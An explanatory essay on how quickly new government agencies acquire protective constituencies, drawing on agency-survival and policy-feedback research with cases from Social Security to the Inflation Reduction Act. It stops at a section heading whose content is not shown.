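# How quickly new government agencies gain defenders after they are created

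## What counts as an agency's death and who counts as its defender

Agencies are government organizations with their own staff, budget and legal duties, such as a food safety regulator or a geological survey. A legislature, president or minister creates an agency, but the politicians who pushed for it eventually lose office, sometimes to people who opposed it from the start. Political scientists have long asked what keeps an agency going after that. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, trace one answer to Herbert Simon and colleagues, who argued in 1950 that agencies survive by drawing power from legislators, clients and other interested groups.

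Simon does not specify how long this kind of support takes to build. In *Organizational Demography*, an encyclopedia entry on the life spans of public bodies, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) describe a vulnerable period early in an agency's life, when its creators can no longer protect it and it has not yet secured a base of support. They hypothesize that this period ends after a little more than a decade, but they did not measure it.

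Two bodies of research are relevant to how long a new agency stays vulnerable. Researchers who study policy feedback examine how an existing policy affects later politics, including the supporters and opponents it creates. Those who study agency survival record when agencies ended and look for what raised or lowered the risk, but they disagree on what counts as an agency's end.

### Four sources of protection

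Suppose a dam bursts and floods a valley, and the governing party and the valley's own senators pass a law that sets up a Dam Inspection Office. These politicians and the groups that lobbied with them are the creating coalition. The law gives the director a fixed six-year term and funds the office from a fee on dam owners, so opponents cannot dismiss the director at will or cut off the office's money through the annual budget. Legal features like these are called structural protection. The office also has general public approval, since 80 percent of voters tell pollsters they like the idea of dam inspections, though few could name the office. Some years later, insurers set their premiums by the office's safety certificates, and engineering firms depend on income from the repairs its inspectors order. If the insurers and engineers would pay lobbyists or go to court to keep the office, it has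 a protective constituency, which means organized groups that gain from an agency's work and will use money, votes, time or legal effort to keep it.

Now the opposition wins the presidency and both chambers. This is a hostile turnover, a change of power that puts an agency's opponents in charge. The founders are in the minority. The 80 percent still approve of the office, but most do nothing to defend it. The fixed term and the fee last only until the new majority repeals them, which it has the votes to do. The insurers and engineers are the ones who can make that repeal politically damaging for legislators who never liked the office.

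In practice, a member of the creating coalition can become part of the constituency if it keeps gaining from the agency, and it may gain from only some of the agency's work. Britain's Food Standards Agency opened in 2000 after a decade of food scares. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, note that some scholars read its creation partly as a response to the big food retailers, who had a stake in credible quality checks. After the 2010 election, a new government took food labeling away from the agency, which had argued against the retailers' interests on that issue. Retailers thus had reason to defend the agency's safety work but little reason to defend its work on labeling.

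A group that an agency serves may oppose the agency rather than defend it. The US Bureau of Agricultural Economics worked on farming, yet the Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' organization, consistently opposed it. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed the bureau and moved its functions to two other services (Lewis 2002, *The Politics of Agency Termination*).

Structural protection and constituencies also strengthen each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Lewis gives two reasons why an agency founded by statute should be harder to close than one that rests on an executive order. Opponents need a new law to close it, and its officials are better placed to win supporters on the congressional committees that write its mandate and budget. If statutory agencies last longer, either reason could explain it.

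### When the clock starts

Measuring how quickly an agency gains defenders requires a starting date, which could be the day the founding law passes, the day the agency opens, or the day it first does something an outsider can gain from, such as paying a benefit or bringing an enforcement case. Suppose a dam safety law passes in January 2030, the office opens in January 2032, its inspectors issue their first repair order in January 2035, and insurers first testify on its behalf in January 2037. The defenders took seven years to appear if we count from the law's passage, five from the office's opening, and two from the first repair order.

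Years can pass between a law and the first benefits paid under it. Congress created old-age insurance under Social Security in 1935, but it scheduled the first benefits for years later and limited them to people who had paid contributions while working. People who were already old and poor in 1935 got nothing from the program.

Counting from the first benefit isolates how fast people organize once they have something to lose. If the count starts when the law is passed, it measures how long the agency has been exposed to political threats. An agency whose staff need five years to bring a first case can face its first hostile president before any outsider has benefited from it. Survival studies tend to use the early dates. Carpenter and Lewis count years from when an agency is "enabled", and Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, count from creation.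 A five-year-old agency in such data may have delivered benefits for far less than five years, which matters when comparing these ages with findings on how quickly beneficiaries mobilize.

### From budget cut to abolition

Opponents in power have several options. Roughly in order of severity:

1. They can cut the budget. The agency keeps its powers, and its staff can do less with them.
2. They can remove its leaders, or enough of them to break the quorum, the minimum number of members a board needs to take formal decisions. As Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, report, Trump did this in early 2025 to the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission by firing members whose terms had not expired.
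3. They can take away powers, as the British government did with food labeling.
4. They can merge the agency into another. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, replaced the Independent Television Commission under a 2003 law and took over the regulatory work of four other bodies as well.
5. They can abolish it. Congress did so in 1995 to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology.

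The order is only rough. A budget cut of 100 percent amounts to abolition. Boin and colleagues describe how the new Republican majority of 1995 denied the US Bureau of Mines its appropriation, and within three months the bureau was gone and more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs. But a formal abolition can leave much of an agency's work in place. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, also in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to carry on the remaining functions. A merger, split or transfer that changes a program without ending it is a mutation, and the program's beneficiaries may hardly notice the change.

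The lower rungs also need fewer people's consent. A president can leave posts empty without asking anyone, but abolishing an agency that Congress established takes an act of Congress. Opponents who lack the votes for that can hollow the agency out, which means leaving it in law while removing its money, staff, leaders or powers. Freeman and Jacobs (2021), legal scholars who sharply criticize the practice, describe it in *Structural Deregulation* as the erosion of an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation while its legal mandate stays on the books. They explain that it is hard to stop because a president can do a good deal of damage through staffing decisions at little legal risk. An administration must usually follow a public procedure to repeal a regulation and then defend the repeal in court, but Congress exempted agency management and personnel from that procedure.

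According to Freeman and Jacobs, the second Trump administration reportedly planned in February 2025 to keep about 290 of the 10,000 staff at the US Agency for International Development. Closing the Department of Education required Congress to act, so the administration planned to hollow it out instead.

Most survival statistics miss agencies that are effectively dead but still exist in law. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) concede that the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board were arguably dead in practice before they were formally abolished. They left such cases out, partly because they judged them rare and partly because deep cuts often come shortly before a formal ending. The first reason looks weaker after 2025.

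### Rival rules for counting deaths

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman began counting agency deaths with his 1976 book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He counted an agency as alive if it had "uninterruptedly maintained organizational boundaries" (quoted in Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll's 2017 review of the field, *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*). An agency that changed its name but kept its boundaries still counted as the same organization.

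Lewis counts an agency as dead in two cases. In the first, the government eliminates the agency and all its functions. In the second, the agency's name, location and functions all change, so it loses its identity as an organization even if its staff and some of its tasks carry on. A change of name alone is not a death under this rule, and neither is the transfer of a whole agency to a new parent department. Boin and colleagues are slightly stricter. They count mergers and splits as deaths, but not cases where an agency changes only its name and some of its functions.

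Greasley and Hanretty define agency death most broadly, counting even a renaming. They reason that reputation belongs to a particular named body with a track record. Investors, companies and campaigners have learned what to expect from that body, and they have to start again if the government renames or merges it. Coding still takes judgment. When Britain's Apple and Pear Research Council joined the Horticultural Development Council in 2003, official reviewers called it a merger, but in practice the second body took over the first one's work, so Greasley and Hanretty recorded the first as dead and the second as surviving.

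| What happens | Kaufman | Boin and colleagues | Lewis | Greasley and Hanretty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name only | Alive | Alive | Alive | Dead |
| New name, location and functions, much the same staff | Alive | Usually alive | Dead | Dead |
| Absorbed by another agency | Dead if no boundary remains | Dead | Usually dead | Dead |
| Abolished with all its functions | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead |
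| Hollowed out, still in law | Alive | Alive | Alive | Alive |

The number of agency deaths a study finds depends partly on its rule for what counts as a death. Kaufman found that about 15 percent of the federal agencies of 1923 had died by 1973, while Lewis counted 251 deaths among 426 agencies created after 1945. The two also studied different sets of agencies, so the rule explains only part of the difference. In *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues suggest that Kaufman may have selected agencies too conservatively and that Lewis's rule may push the death count up.

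Each rule creates a different problem for studying defenders. If renamings count as deaths, the data will include defeats that an agency's supporters never bothered to resist. The US AI center, a Commerce Department body founded as the US AI Safety Institute and since renamed, would already count as dead. Under Kaufman's rule, an agency can count as a survivor even after its clients have lost everything they valued in it. The last row of the table shows the most serious problem, which is that no rule counts the form of attack that needs the fewest votes.

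### The hazard rate

Survival researchers mostly report risk as a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year, among those that have survived until then. With yearly data the sum is simple:

hazard in year *t* = agencies that end in year *t* ÷ agencies still alive at the start of year *t*

If 100 agencies are founded together and ten end in the first year, the hazard that year is 10 percent. If nine of the remaining 90 end in the second year, the hazard is still 10 percent, even though fewer agencies ended. If four of the remaining 81 end in the third year, the hazard drops to about 5 percent. Small yearly hazards also add up. A steady hazard of 5 percent would leave about 60 of 100 agencies after ten years.

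An agency that still exists when a study ends adds its observed years to the denominator of the death rate but adds no death to the numerator. In Lewis's data, the Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972 and closed in 1995, has 23 yearly observations, and the last one marks its death.

### How to tell that defenders exist

Survival alone is poor evidence that an agency has a constituency. An agency may last because of its statute, because its opponents hold only one branch of government, or because closing it costs too much. Carpenter and Lewis list costs such as severance pay and relocation for staff, money to placate the agency's constituents, and spending to buy the approval of other politicians. The payments to constituents do suggest that the agency has defenders, since politicians would have little reason to placate a group that could not cause trouble.

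Groups' actions are better evidence. Testimony at a hearing is the weakest sign of support, because it takes only an afternoon and committee leaders choose many of the witnesses. Lobbying costs money and often leaves a dated public record, but one has to check what the lobbyists asked for, because a regulated company may lobby to shrink an agency's budget. Lawsuits cost still more, but their value as evidence depends on who sues. When the Trump administration moved against the Agency for International Development, unions of federal employees sued on behalf of its staff, and a judge issued a limited order in their favor. The unions were real defenders, but they were protecting jobs and would probably have done the same for almost any agency, so their suit is little evidence that foreign aid work had won supporters outside the government.

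Votes that legislators cast against their own party are the most telling. When a member of the party that wants the agency gone votes to keep it, party loyalty cannot be the reason, and pressure from people who gain from the agency becomes a likely one. Support from a member of the coalition that created the agency may only be loyalty to an old project. Even a legislator who breaks with their party may simply have come to like the agency, so it is still worth asking who lobbied them.

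All of these signs appear mainly when somebody attacks the agency, so its defenders may have existed for years before they first show themselves. Opponents who expect a hard fight may also never start one, so the strongest constituencies could leave the least evidence.

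## How programs create their own defenders, and how long it takes

In his 1935 book on how the US Congress came to raise tariffs on a long list of imports in 1930, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". A tariff makes some manufacturers richer, so at the next revision they have more money for lobbying and more to lose. Most political scientists nevertheless kept studying how politics produces policy and neglected the reverse. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed the work of those who had begun to study how policy shapes politics, and researchers on policy feedback still use its distinctions.

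Nearly all of this evidence comes from programs that pay, insure or educate people, and most regulators do none of these things. Still, these programs are the easiest place to observe a group of defenders forming, because the benefits start on a known date and researchers can count the recipients.

### What a program gives people and what they learn from it

Pierson separates resource effects from interpretive effects. A policy has resource effects when it gives people a reason to organize or the means to do it. Civil War pensions gave American veterans a reason, and they organized to demand further increases after Congress made the pensions more generous. The Swedish government gave labor unions the means by letting them run the unemployment insurance funds. This encouraged workers who wanted the insurance to join a union, and union membership rose quickly in countries that chose this design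 and settled at a higher level than elsewhere.

The AARP, the American lobby for older people, grew by selling its members health insurance that the government did not provide. After Medicare, the federal health insurance program for the elderly, was created, the AARP sold policies to cover what Medicare did not. Many people joined for the insurance, which gave the organization members it could mobilize on other issues, including pensions.

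Policies can also lead people to make commitments that are expensive to reverse, an effect Pierson calls lock-in. Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's contributions. If Congress moved everyone to private accounts, current workers would have to pay for their parents' retirement while saving for their own. Pierson believes this made large-scale privatization unthinkable under President Reagan, however strong the pensioners' lobby was.

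Britain had no such obstacle. Labour and Conservative governments kept replacing each other in the 1960s and 1970s, and the country never developed a mature pension scheme tied to earnings. Margaret Thatcher's government could therefore push people toward private pensions in the 1980s. This case is the closest in Pierson's review to the situation of a young agency, because hostile governments took over before the program could mature.

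Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy about their interests, their allies and the politicians responsible. Pierson borrows two conditions from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. An effect must be visible, meaning people notice it, and traceable, meaning they can link it to a government action and to somebody who deserves the credit or blame. A steelmaker sees at once what a tariff does to its profits, but a shopper who pays more for a washing machine as a result will probably never think of trade policy. Delay makes an effect harder to trace because other possible causes accumulate between the law and its result.

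The people a program affects can also defend it more easily if they already talk to one another. Dairy farmers share a trade and will hear about a cut in milk supports. People who lose a disability payment have no comparable network, and each may see the loss as personal bad luck.

New programs can organize opponents as well as supporters. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulatory laws that covered many industries at once, and executives who had never had much in common found they had a shared opponent. They founded or revived organizations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. A program can even create a lobby that later opposes a related agency. Pierson cites the economist Mancur Olson's view that the government created the Farm Bureau, the federation that later opposed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics.

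### Where the chain breaks

To become a program's defender, someone has to receive a benefit, notice it, connect it to the program, learn that the program is in danger, and then put pressure on a legislator. Most people don't complete all of these steps. Suppose a program helps a million people. If half of them notice a difference, half of those know where it came from, and one in ten of those belongs to a group that watches the program's budget, only 25,000 people might act when the budget is threatened. An industry with a dozen firms and a trade association would lose hardly any potential defenders this way.

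Chance also plays a part. Pierson argues that small advantages matter most where few interest groups exist yet, because the organizations that form early tend to keep their lead. He acknowledged that he could not say how often any of this happens. Persuasive examples were easy to find in 1993, but researchers had mostly picked cases in which feedback had occurred.

### Evidence from pensions, education and health insurance

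Older Americans are now known for their political activity, but they were once the age group least likely to take part, according to a set of university course notes, *Discussion Questions for 17.317, U.S. Social Policy*. Social Security may explain the change, but so may better health, more schooling and more free time. To separate these explanations, Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, looked at what older people did specifically about Social Security. In almost every kind of political activity, people do more as their income rises. But older people with lower incomes, who depend on Social Security most, were more likely than those with higher incomes to write letters about it. They were also more likely to vote or give money with it in mind, though the difference was smaller.

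Free time or schooling would not produce that pattern, so it is good evidence that people defend a program because they need it. We can learn little from it about how quickly they start defending one, because Campbell was observing a program that had paid monthly benefits for decades.

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans of the Second World War to study or train. *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement* (Mettler 2002) reports that about 7.8 million veterans, or 51 percent of those who returned, used these benefits. *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy*, Mettler's summary of her findings, says that users reported involvement in 50 percent more civic associations than nonusers and became more active in politics. Veterans chose whether to use the benefits, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who signed up. Veterans who became more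 active citizens because of the program also may not have done anything to defend the agency that paid their tuition.

The best causal evidence comes from the uneven expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was meant to expand Medicaid in every state, but in 2012 the Supreme Court let each state decide for itself. When the expansion began in January 2014, a poor adult in Kentucky could enroll, while a similar adult across the border in Tennessee could not. *The Politics of Policy* (Clinton and Sances, 2018) compared similar counties in neighboring states that had made different choices.

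The Medicaid expansion cut the share of people without insurance by about ten percentage points in counties where many qualified. Voter registration there rose by three to four points relative to similar counties in states that had not expanded, and the gain lasted into 2016. Turnout was up to three points higher in 2014, but that difference had disappeared by 2016. Clinton and Sances detected no effect on registration in counties where few people qualified. This makes it unlikely that angry opponents caused the increase, since opponents tended to be wealthier and already insured.

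Even the lasting part of the effect may have little to do with gratitude. A 1993 law requires public assistance agencies to offer voter registration, so people may have registered simply because they were offered the form when they applied for Medicaid. In *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, Sances and Clinton used nearly 300,000 survey responses to estimate that the expansion also had a small effect on attitudes, making people 2.2 percentage points less likely to support repealing the Affordable Care Act.

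Nearly three years after the benefit began, one of the largest social programs in decades had had no detectable effect on turnout and had changed few minds. This is consistent with Jacobs and Mettler's work on the same law, *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, which concludes that feedback does not always occur and that other influences can offset it.

People who lose a benefit may not fight for it. The health policy outlet Tradeoffs (2023) describes a study by Jake Haselswerdt and Jamila Michener that linked Medicaid losses in Tennessee to lower voter turnout. If that holds generally, a program's defenders have to act before a cut takes effect, because some of them will stop voting afterwards.

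### Programs that fail to gain defenders, or make enemies

Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* follows several American reforms after Congress passed them. He asks whether each reform changed the groups around it, and in particular whether firms and other organizations invested money on the assumption that it would last. Airline deregulation passed this test. After 1978, airlines rebuilt their networks and new carriers entered the market. Congress also closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, so anyone who wanted the old rules back had no agency to ask. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did worse. It closed loopholes to pay for lower rates, which gave everyone a small benefit. But it left in place the lobbyists and committees that could open new loopholes, and they opened them over the following years.

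In a 2013 article, Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer list three reasons a new policy may fail to remake politics. It may be badly designed for that purpose, the institutions around it may be too weak or work against it, or it may arrive at a bad time. They wrote after the Affordable Care Act passed but before most people could benefit from it, and they warned its supporters not to count on feedback to save it.

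In a 2015 article, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's own effects enlarge the group that wants to change it. This can happen in three ways. The policy may impose losses that organized groups did not foresee. Politicians may dramatize its drawbacks to voters, who tend to feel losses more sharply than gains. Or experience with the policy may reveal better alternatives to people who once saw none. All three can occur alongside the ordinary feedback that builds support, so a program may gain supporters and opponents in the same year.

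The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act is the classic example of a fast reversal. Congress passed it in 1988, with the AARP's support, to protect older people from very large medical bills. Beneficiaries had to pay for it, partly through a new income tax surcharge on those who were better off, many of whom already had similar coverage from a former employer. The surcharge applied from 1989, but the cap on doctors' bills and most of the drug coverage were to start later. This reversed the order that Pierson notes politicians prefer, with benefits early and costs late. Angry older people confronted their representatives, and Congress repealed most of the law before the end of 1989.

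The older Americans who forced the repeal of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act belonged to the best organized group of beneficiaries in the country. They had become good at politics over twenty years of Medicare and nearly fifty of Social Security checks, and they used that skill against a program designed for them. The AARP's endorsement counted for little once its own members objected.

### How long it took

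The table gives the dates for five programs. The test is the first time that either opponents had a realistic chance to end or cut the program, or it would lapse unless Congress acted.

| Program | Law | Main benefits began | Test | Law to test | Benefits to test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | 1935 | 1940 | 1953, Republicans hold the presidency and Congress | 18 years | 13 years | Expanded in 1954 |
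| Medicare catastrophic coverage | 1988 | 1989, in part | 1989, revolt by beneficiaries | 1 year | Under 1 year | Repealed |
| Affordable Care Act | 2010 | 2014 | 2017, repeal bills | 7 years | 3 years | Survived, with changes |
| Enhanced insurance subsidies | 2021 | 2021 | End of 2025, expiry date | Nearly 5 years | Nearly 5 years | Lapsed |
| Inflation Reduction Act energy credits | 2022 | 2023 for most | 2025, budget law | 3 years | About 2 years | Several ended early, others kept |

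Social Security had far more time than any of the other programs to gain defenders. Its opponents did not control both the presidency and Congress until 1953, and by then millions of people were drawing pensions and tens of millions were paying in. President Eisenhower signed an expansion the following year. AARP, the lobby most people associate with the program, was not founded until 1958, so it had no part in defending the program then. Clinton and Sances add that Social Security has been largely free of party conflict since 1936, which makes it a poor guide to how a program fares when one party wants to abolish it.

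The Affordable Care Act is a better guide, because no Republican in either chamber voted for it. Republicans won the House a few months after it passed and voted repeatedly to repeal it, and President Obama vetoed a repeal bill in January 2016. The coalition that passed the law protected it for seven years by holding the presidency. Had Obama lost the 2012 election, a new president could have started dismantling the law in 2013, a year before the main benefits began.

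In 2017, the House passed a repeal bill, but the Senate version failed after three Republicans voted against it. Given the weak turnout effects, a new bloc of Medicaid voters probably wasn't the reason. The hospital and doctors' associations, which were decades older than the law, had opposed the House bill. Robinson Meyer argues in a Heatmap podcast interview, *A New Theory About Why Biden’s Big Climate Law Failed*, that the public rallied to one provision, the rule that insurers cannot refuse people because of an existing illness. Under either explanation, the law gave existing organizations more to protect and ordinary people a right they could easily describe, so it did not have to build its defenders from nothing in three years.

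### The energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, was a deliberate attempt to use feedback. It offered tax credits to companies that built solar and wind farms or made batteries and other clean energy equipment, and much of the investment went to Republican-held districts. Supporters hoped those districts would protect the law. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans urged their party to keep the credits. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy*, counted 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, based partly on how much money was flowing into their districts.

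In July 2025 Congress passed a tax and spending law that ended tax credits for electric car buyers and sharply shortened those for wind and solar power. Two House Republicans voted against the final bill.

In July 2023, 71 percent of Americans said they knew little or nothing about the Inflation Reduction Act, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and measured how far each lived from a new clean energy project. They compared people within the same state, adjusting for local conditions that might affect both where companies build and what residents think.

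People living nearest to a project were six to seven percentage points more likely to have noticed one than people living farthest away, but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. The survey was large enough to rule out an effect on credit of about seven points or more, but not a smaller one. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that, nationally, 49 percent held their governor responsible for new projects and 41 percent held Biden responsible.

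Gazmararian and colleagues then collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on about two thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half, mostly soon after the law passed. Companies thanked governors and local officials more often than they thanked Biden. Republican governors spoke about 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden for any of them. Gazmararian told Heatmap that when he asked a local politician in Weirton, West Virginia, the politician credited the governor's dog, which had its own seat at ribbon cuttings, with the battery plant being built on the site of an old steel mill there.

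The governors had a fair claim, because states competed for these plants with their own tax breaks, land and roads, and a tax credit is only one of several reasons a company might build in a given town. The credits are therefore a weak way to win public gratitude, even when they work well as economic policy.

Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared voters in counties that received clean energy factories with voters in similar counties that did not. In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, they report no sign of extra support for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, in the counties with factories. They also interviewed people around two Ford battery plants. The plant in Calhoun County, Michigan, had 1,700 planned jobs. The one in Hardin County, Kentucky, had 5,000, or one for every 22 residents.

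Many of the future workers did not live near the plants yet, so they could not organize there. Electricians and builders got good work at once, but they move from job to job and are more loyal to their union than to any one site. Opponents of the Michigan plant, by contrast, already lived next to it. In August 2024, three challengers who campaigned against the local board's support for the project won their primary by wide margins. The local leaders who had brought the plants in did not help defend the federal law either, because they believed their own money was safe whatever Congress did. In December 2025, Ford announced that both plants would move away from electric car batteries and that it would lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

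Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law earlier in Biden's term would have made much difference. Both states had been trying to attract carmakers for decades, and Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law existed, so an earlier law would not have brought the workers in much sooner. But this argument concerns a difference of only a year or so, and their interviews offer little evidence of what workers would do after ten years in their jobs.

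Companies defended the program better than voters did. Gazmararian points out that lobbyists tell firms which provisions pay them, and trade groups fought for specific credits in 2025. The law kept credits for energy storage, nuclear and geothermal power, and Meyer thinks Republicans wrote the wind and solar cuts to spare projects whose owners had already committed money. Carmakers worked harder for the manufacturing credit than for the credit for electric car buyers. This looks like a young protective constituency saving part of a program. Gazmararian offers another explanation, which is that the surviving technologies already had supporters in both parties, so some of their credits might have lasted without much lobbying.

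He also doubts that lobbyists can save the tax credits on their own. A Republican legislator who breaks with the party to save a factory's credit takes a risk, and benefits only if voters at home understand what the vote was about. The risk was greater here because the credits were a small part of a bill full of tax cuts that the party's leaders badly wanted.

The researchers draw different lessons about credit. Tingley told DeSmith that politicians who stand "behind the curtain" run a risk, since voters cannot reward help they do not know about. Gazmararian told Heatmap that sharing credit with governors and companies may make a policy last longer, because a program that carries one president's name becomes a target for the next president. Both could be right, because winning votes for a program's founders is a different goal from keeping the program alive. For an agency that will outlive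 the coalition that created it, Gazmararian's point seems more useful. He adds that local groups people already trust, such as unions and civic organizations, have to explain where the benefit comes from. *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies*, from the Scholars Strategy Network, similarly recommends explaining the benefits deliberately and making it easier for local beneficiaries to organize.

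### The insurance subsidies

The Affordable Care Act subsidized private insurance for people with modest incomes. In 2021 Congress increased the subsidies and opened them to people with higher incomes, and the 2022 energy law also extended these enhanced subsidies through the end of 2025. Families can easily connect this benefit to the program, because they see their monthly premium and would see it rise if the subsidy ended. Gazmararian rejects comparisons between the energy credits and the Affordable Care Act because the act's benefits go directly to people who know they receive them.

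The defense was correspondingly stronger. In the autumn of 2025 Senate Democrats refused to pass a government funding bill without an extension of the subsidies, and much of the federal government shut down for 43 days. In December four Republican senators voted for a three-year extension, which fell short of the 60 votes it needed. In January 2026, after the subsidies had lapsed, the House passed a three-year extension with 17 Republicans in favor, over the objections of their leaders.

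Judged by votes against one's own party, this program had much stronger support than the energy credits. Some of those votes may have been easy to cast, since House members knew that the Senate had just rejected the same idea. Even so, 17 defections would have been more than enough to defeat a repeal bill in such an evenly divided House. They could not protect the subsidies in that way because Congress had given the subsidies an end date. Opponents only had to wait, while defenders needed a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign. A new agency whose founding law expires after a few years likewise needs much more support to survive than one with a permanent statute.

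## Whether regulators and expert bodies gain defenders more slowly than benefit programs

A pension office pays people every month, and they notice if the money stops. A regulator tells companies what they may not do, and an expert body mostly writes reports. The standard argument for why such agencies should gain defenders slowly draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson and the economist Mancur Olson:

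1. Regulation often puts heavy costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits thinly over many people.
2. People who each gain a little rarely organize.
3. Firms that each lose a lot do organize, and most already belong to a trade association.
4. A new regulator therefore has organized opponents on its first day and has to wait for organized defenders.

### Concentrated costs and thin benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on few people or on many. Nearly everyone pays for Social Security and expects to draw it, so no small group has an unusual amount at stake. A crop subsidy is worth a great deal to a few farmers and costs each taxpayer pennies, so the farmers fight for it and hardly anyone opposes them. Car safety rules and pollution limits benefit many people at the expense of a few. Wilson thought such laws usually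 pass only when someone stirs up the public, often after a scandal or disaster, as the lawyer Ralph Nader did over unsafe cars in the mid-1960s.

Suppose the imaginary Dam Inspection Office costs 40 dam owners $1 million each a year and saves four million people downstream an average of $20 each in flood losses. The benefits come to $80 million, twice the costs. But a dam owner could spend $200,000 a year on lobbyists to get rid of the office and still save $800,000 a year if the lobbying worked, while a resident who took an afternoon off work to defend the office would lose more in wages than the $20 it saves them.

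The residents could raise $4 million by giving a dollar each, but Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why they probably won't. One missing dollar doesn't change the outcome, and the office protects people who gave nothing just as well as those who paid. Olson concluded that large groups organize only if someone can force members to contribute or offer them something that outsiders don't get, as the AARP did with insurance. Small groups organize more easily, and sometimes a single member gains enough to pay the whole cost.

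All of these premises have exceptions. Some firms gain from regulation. A company benefits from a standard it already meets when its rivals have to pay to meet it, and one that sells in every state may prefer a single federal rule to fifty state rules. Expert bodies impose no direct costs on anyone, so they may start without organized opponents. For example, according to Gray and colleagues' *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003), there was little opposition in 1989 when Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, which paid for studies of which medical treatments work.

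Olson's theory does not easily explain the many environmental and consumer groups that Americans founded in the 1960s and 1970s. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed interest groups in Washington and reported in 1983 that most citizen groups had started with money from a patron, such as a foundation, a wealthy donor or the government. A group with a patron does not need to collect a dollar from everybody. But patrons can withdraw their money, and most fund work on a cause, which may not include defending one agency's budget.

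Both supporters and opponents are organized on the first day, since the supporters have just won the vote that created the agency. The imbalance develops afterwards, because dam owners get a repair bill every year while the campaigners who won the law turn to something else. The argument that opponents are better organized therefore applies best to the years after the founding campaign breaks up and before anyone depends on the agency.

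### Bernstein's life cycle

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) gives a pessimistic account of a regulatory commission's life in four stages. During gestation, reformers campaign for a law, often for twenty years or more. In its youth, the commission is eager but inexperienced. It faces companies with better lawyers, and the public stops paying attention because it assumes the problem is solved. In maturity, its officials avoid fights and come to see the industry's health as part of their job. In old age, they mainly protect the companies they regulate, until a scandal starts the process again.

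If Bernstein is right, the firms a regulator oversees eventually become its defenders. Trucking fits this well. The Interstate Commerce Commission kept new competitors out and let haulers set rates together. When Congress considered loosening those controls in 1980, the truckers' trade association and the Teamsters union fought the bill. They lost, so even rich and well-organized defenders can't always protect a regulator's powers.

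Bernstein gave no durations for the later stages, and he generalized from a handful of commissions, several of which oversaw a single industry. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers thousands of unrelated products and has no single industry to ally with. Old agencies can also oppose the industries they regulate. The Civil Aeronautics Board was about forty years old when its chairman, Alfred Kahn, pushed for airline deregulation in the late 1970s over the objections of most big airlines.

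### Who might defend such a body

An agency's staff are its earliest possible defenders because they have jobs to lose from their first day. Federal law limits agencies' use of their own budgets to lobby Congress, so staff need a union or a lawyer to act for them. There also have to be enough staff to matter to a legislator.

Advocacy groups may be older than the agency, since some helped create it. They can defend it if they learn of a threat in time and have funding for the work. A group that regularly files complaints with the agency or publishes the agency's data will learn of a threat sooner than one that campaigned for the law creating the agency and then turned to other issues.

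State officials have little reason to defend a federal regulator that duplicates their own work. They have more reason to if federal money supports an office in their state, because if that money ended, they would have to replace it or lay people off.

Members of the legislative committee that oversees an agency can protect it with little effort by writing its funding into a bill. They want something in return, such as useful answers or a project they can take credit for. A single election can replace the committee's leaders, however good their relationship with the agency is.

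Professional users, such as doctors, insurers and engineers, become an agency's defenders only if they rely on its output in their own work and have no easy substitute. Even then, they may not need the agency to stay open. Senator Tom Daschle placed an article in the Congressional Record (1995) reporting that the health research agency had distributed 26 million copies of its treatment guidelines, and that a hospital group in Salt Lake City had saved $240,000 in six months at one hospital by following one on preventing pressure sores. The group would have kept saving money even if Congress had closed the agency, because it already had the guideline. Users of a survey or database that needs updating every year would lose more if the agency closed.

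Firms that have already paid to comply with a rule can also become its defenders. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency finished a rule limiting mercury from power plants, which much of the industry had opposed. By 2018 power companies had spent more than $18 billion on compliance. When the Trump administration was reconsidering the rule's legal basis, their trade associations asked it to leave the limits in place. The companies worried about recovering the cost of equipment they had already bought from customers if the law no longer required it. The change in the industry's position took about six years, and the companies were defending one rule rather than the agency that wrote it.

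### Two programs from one trade law
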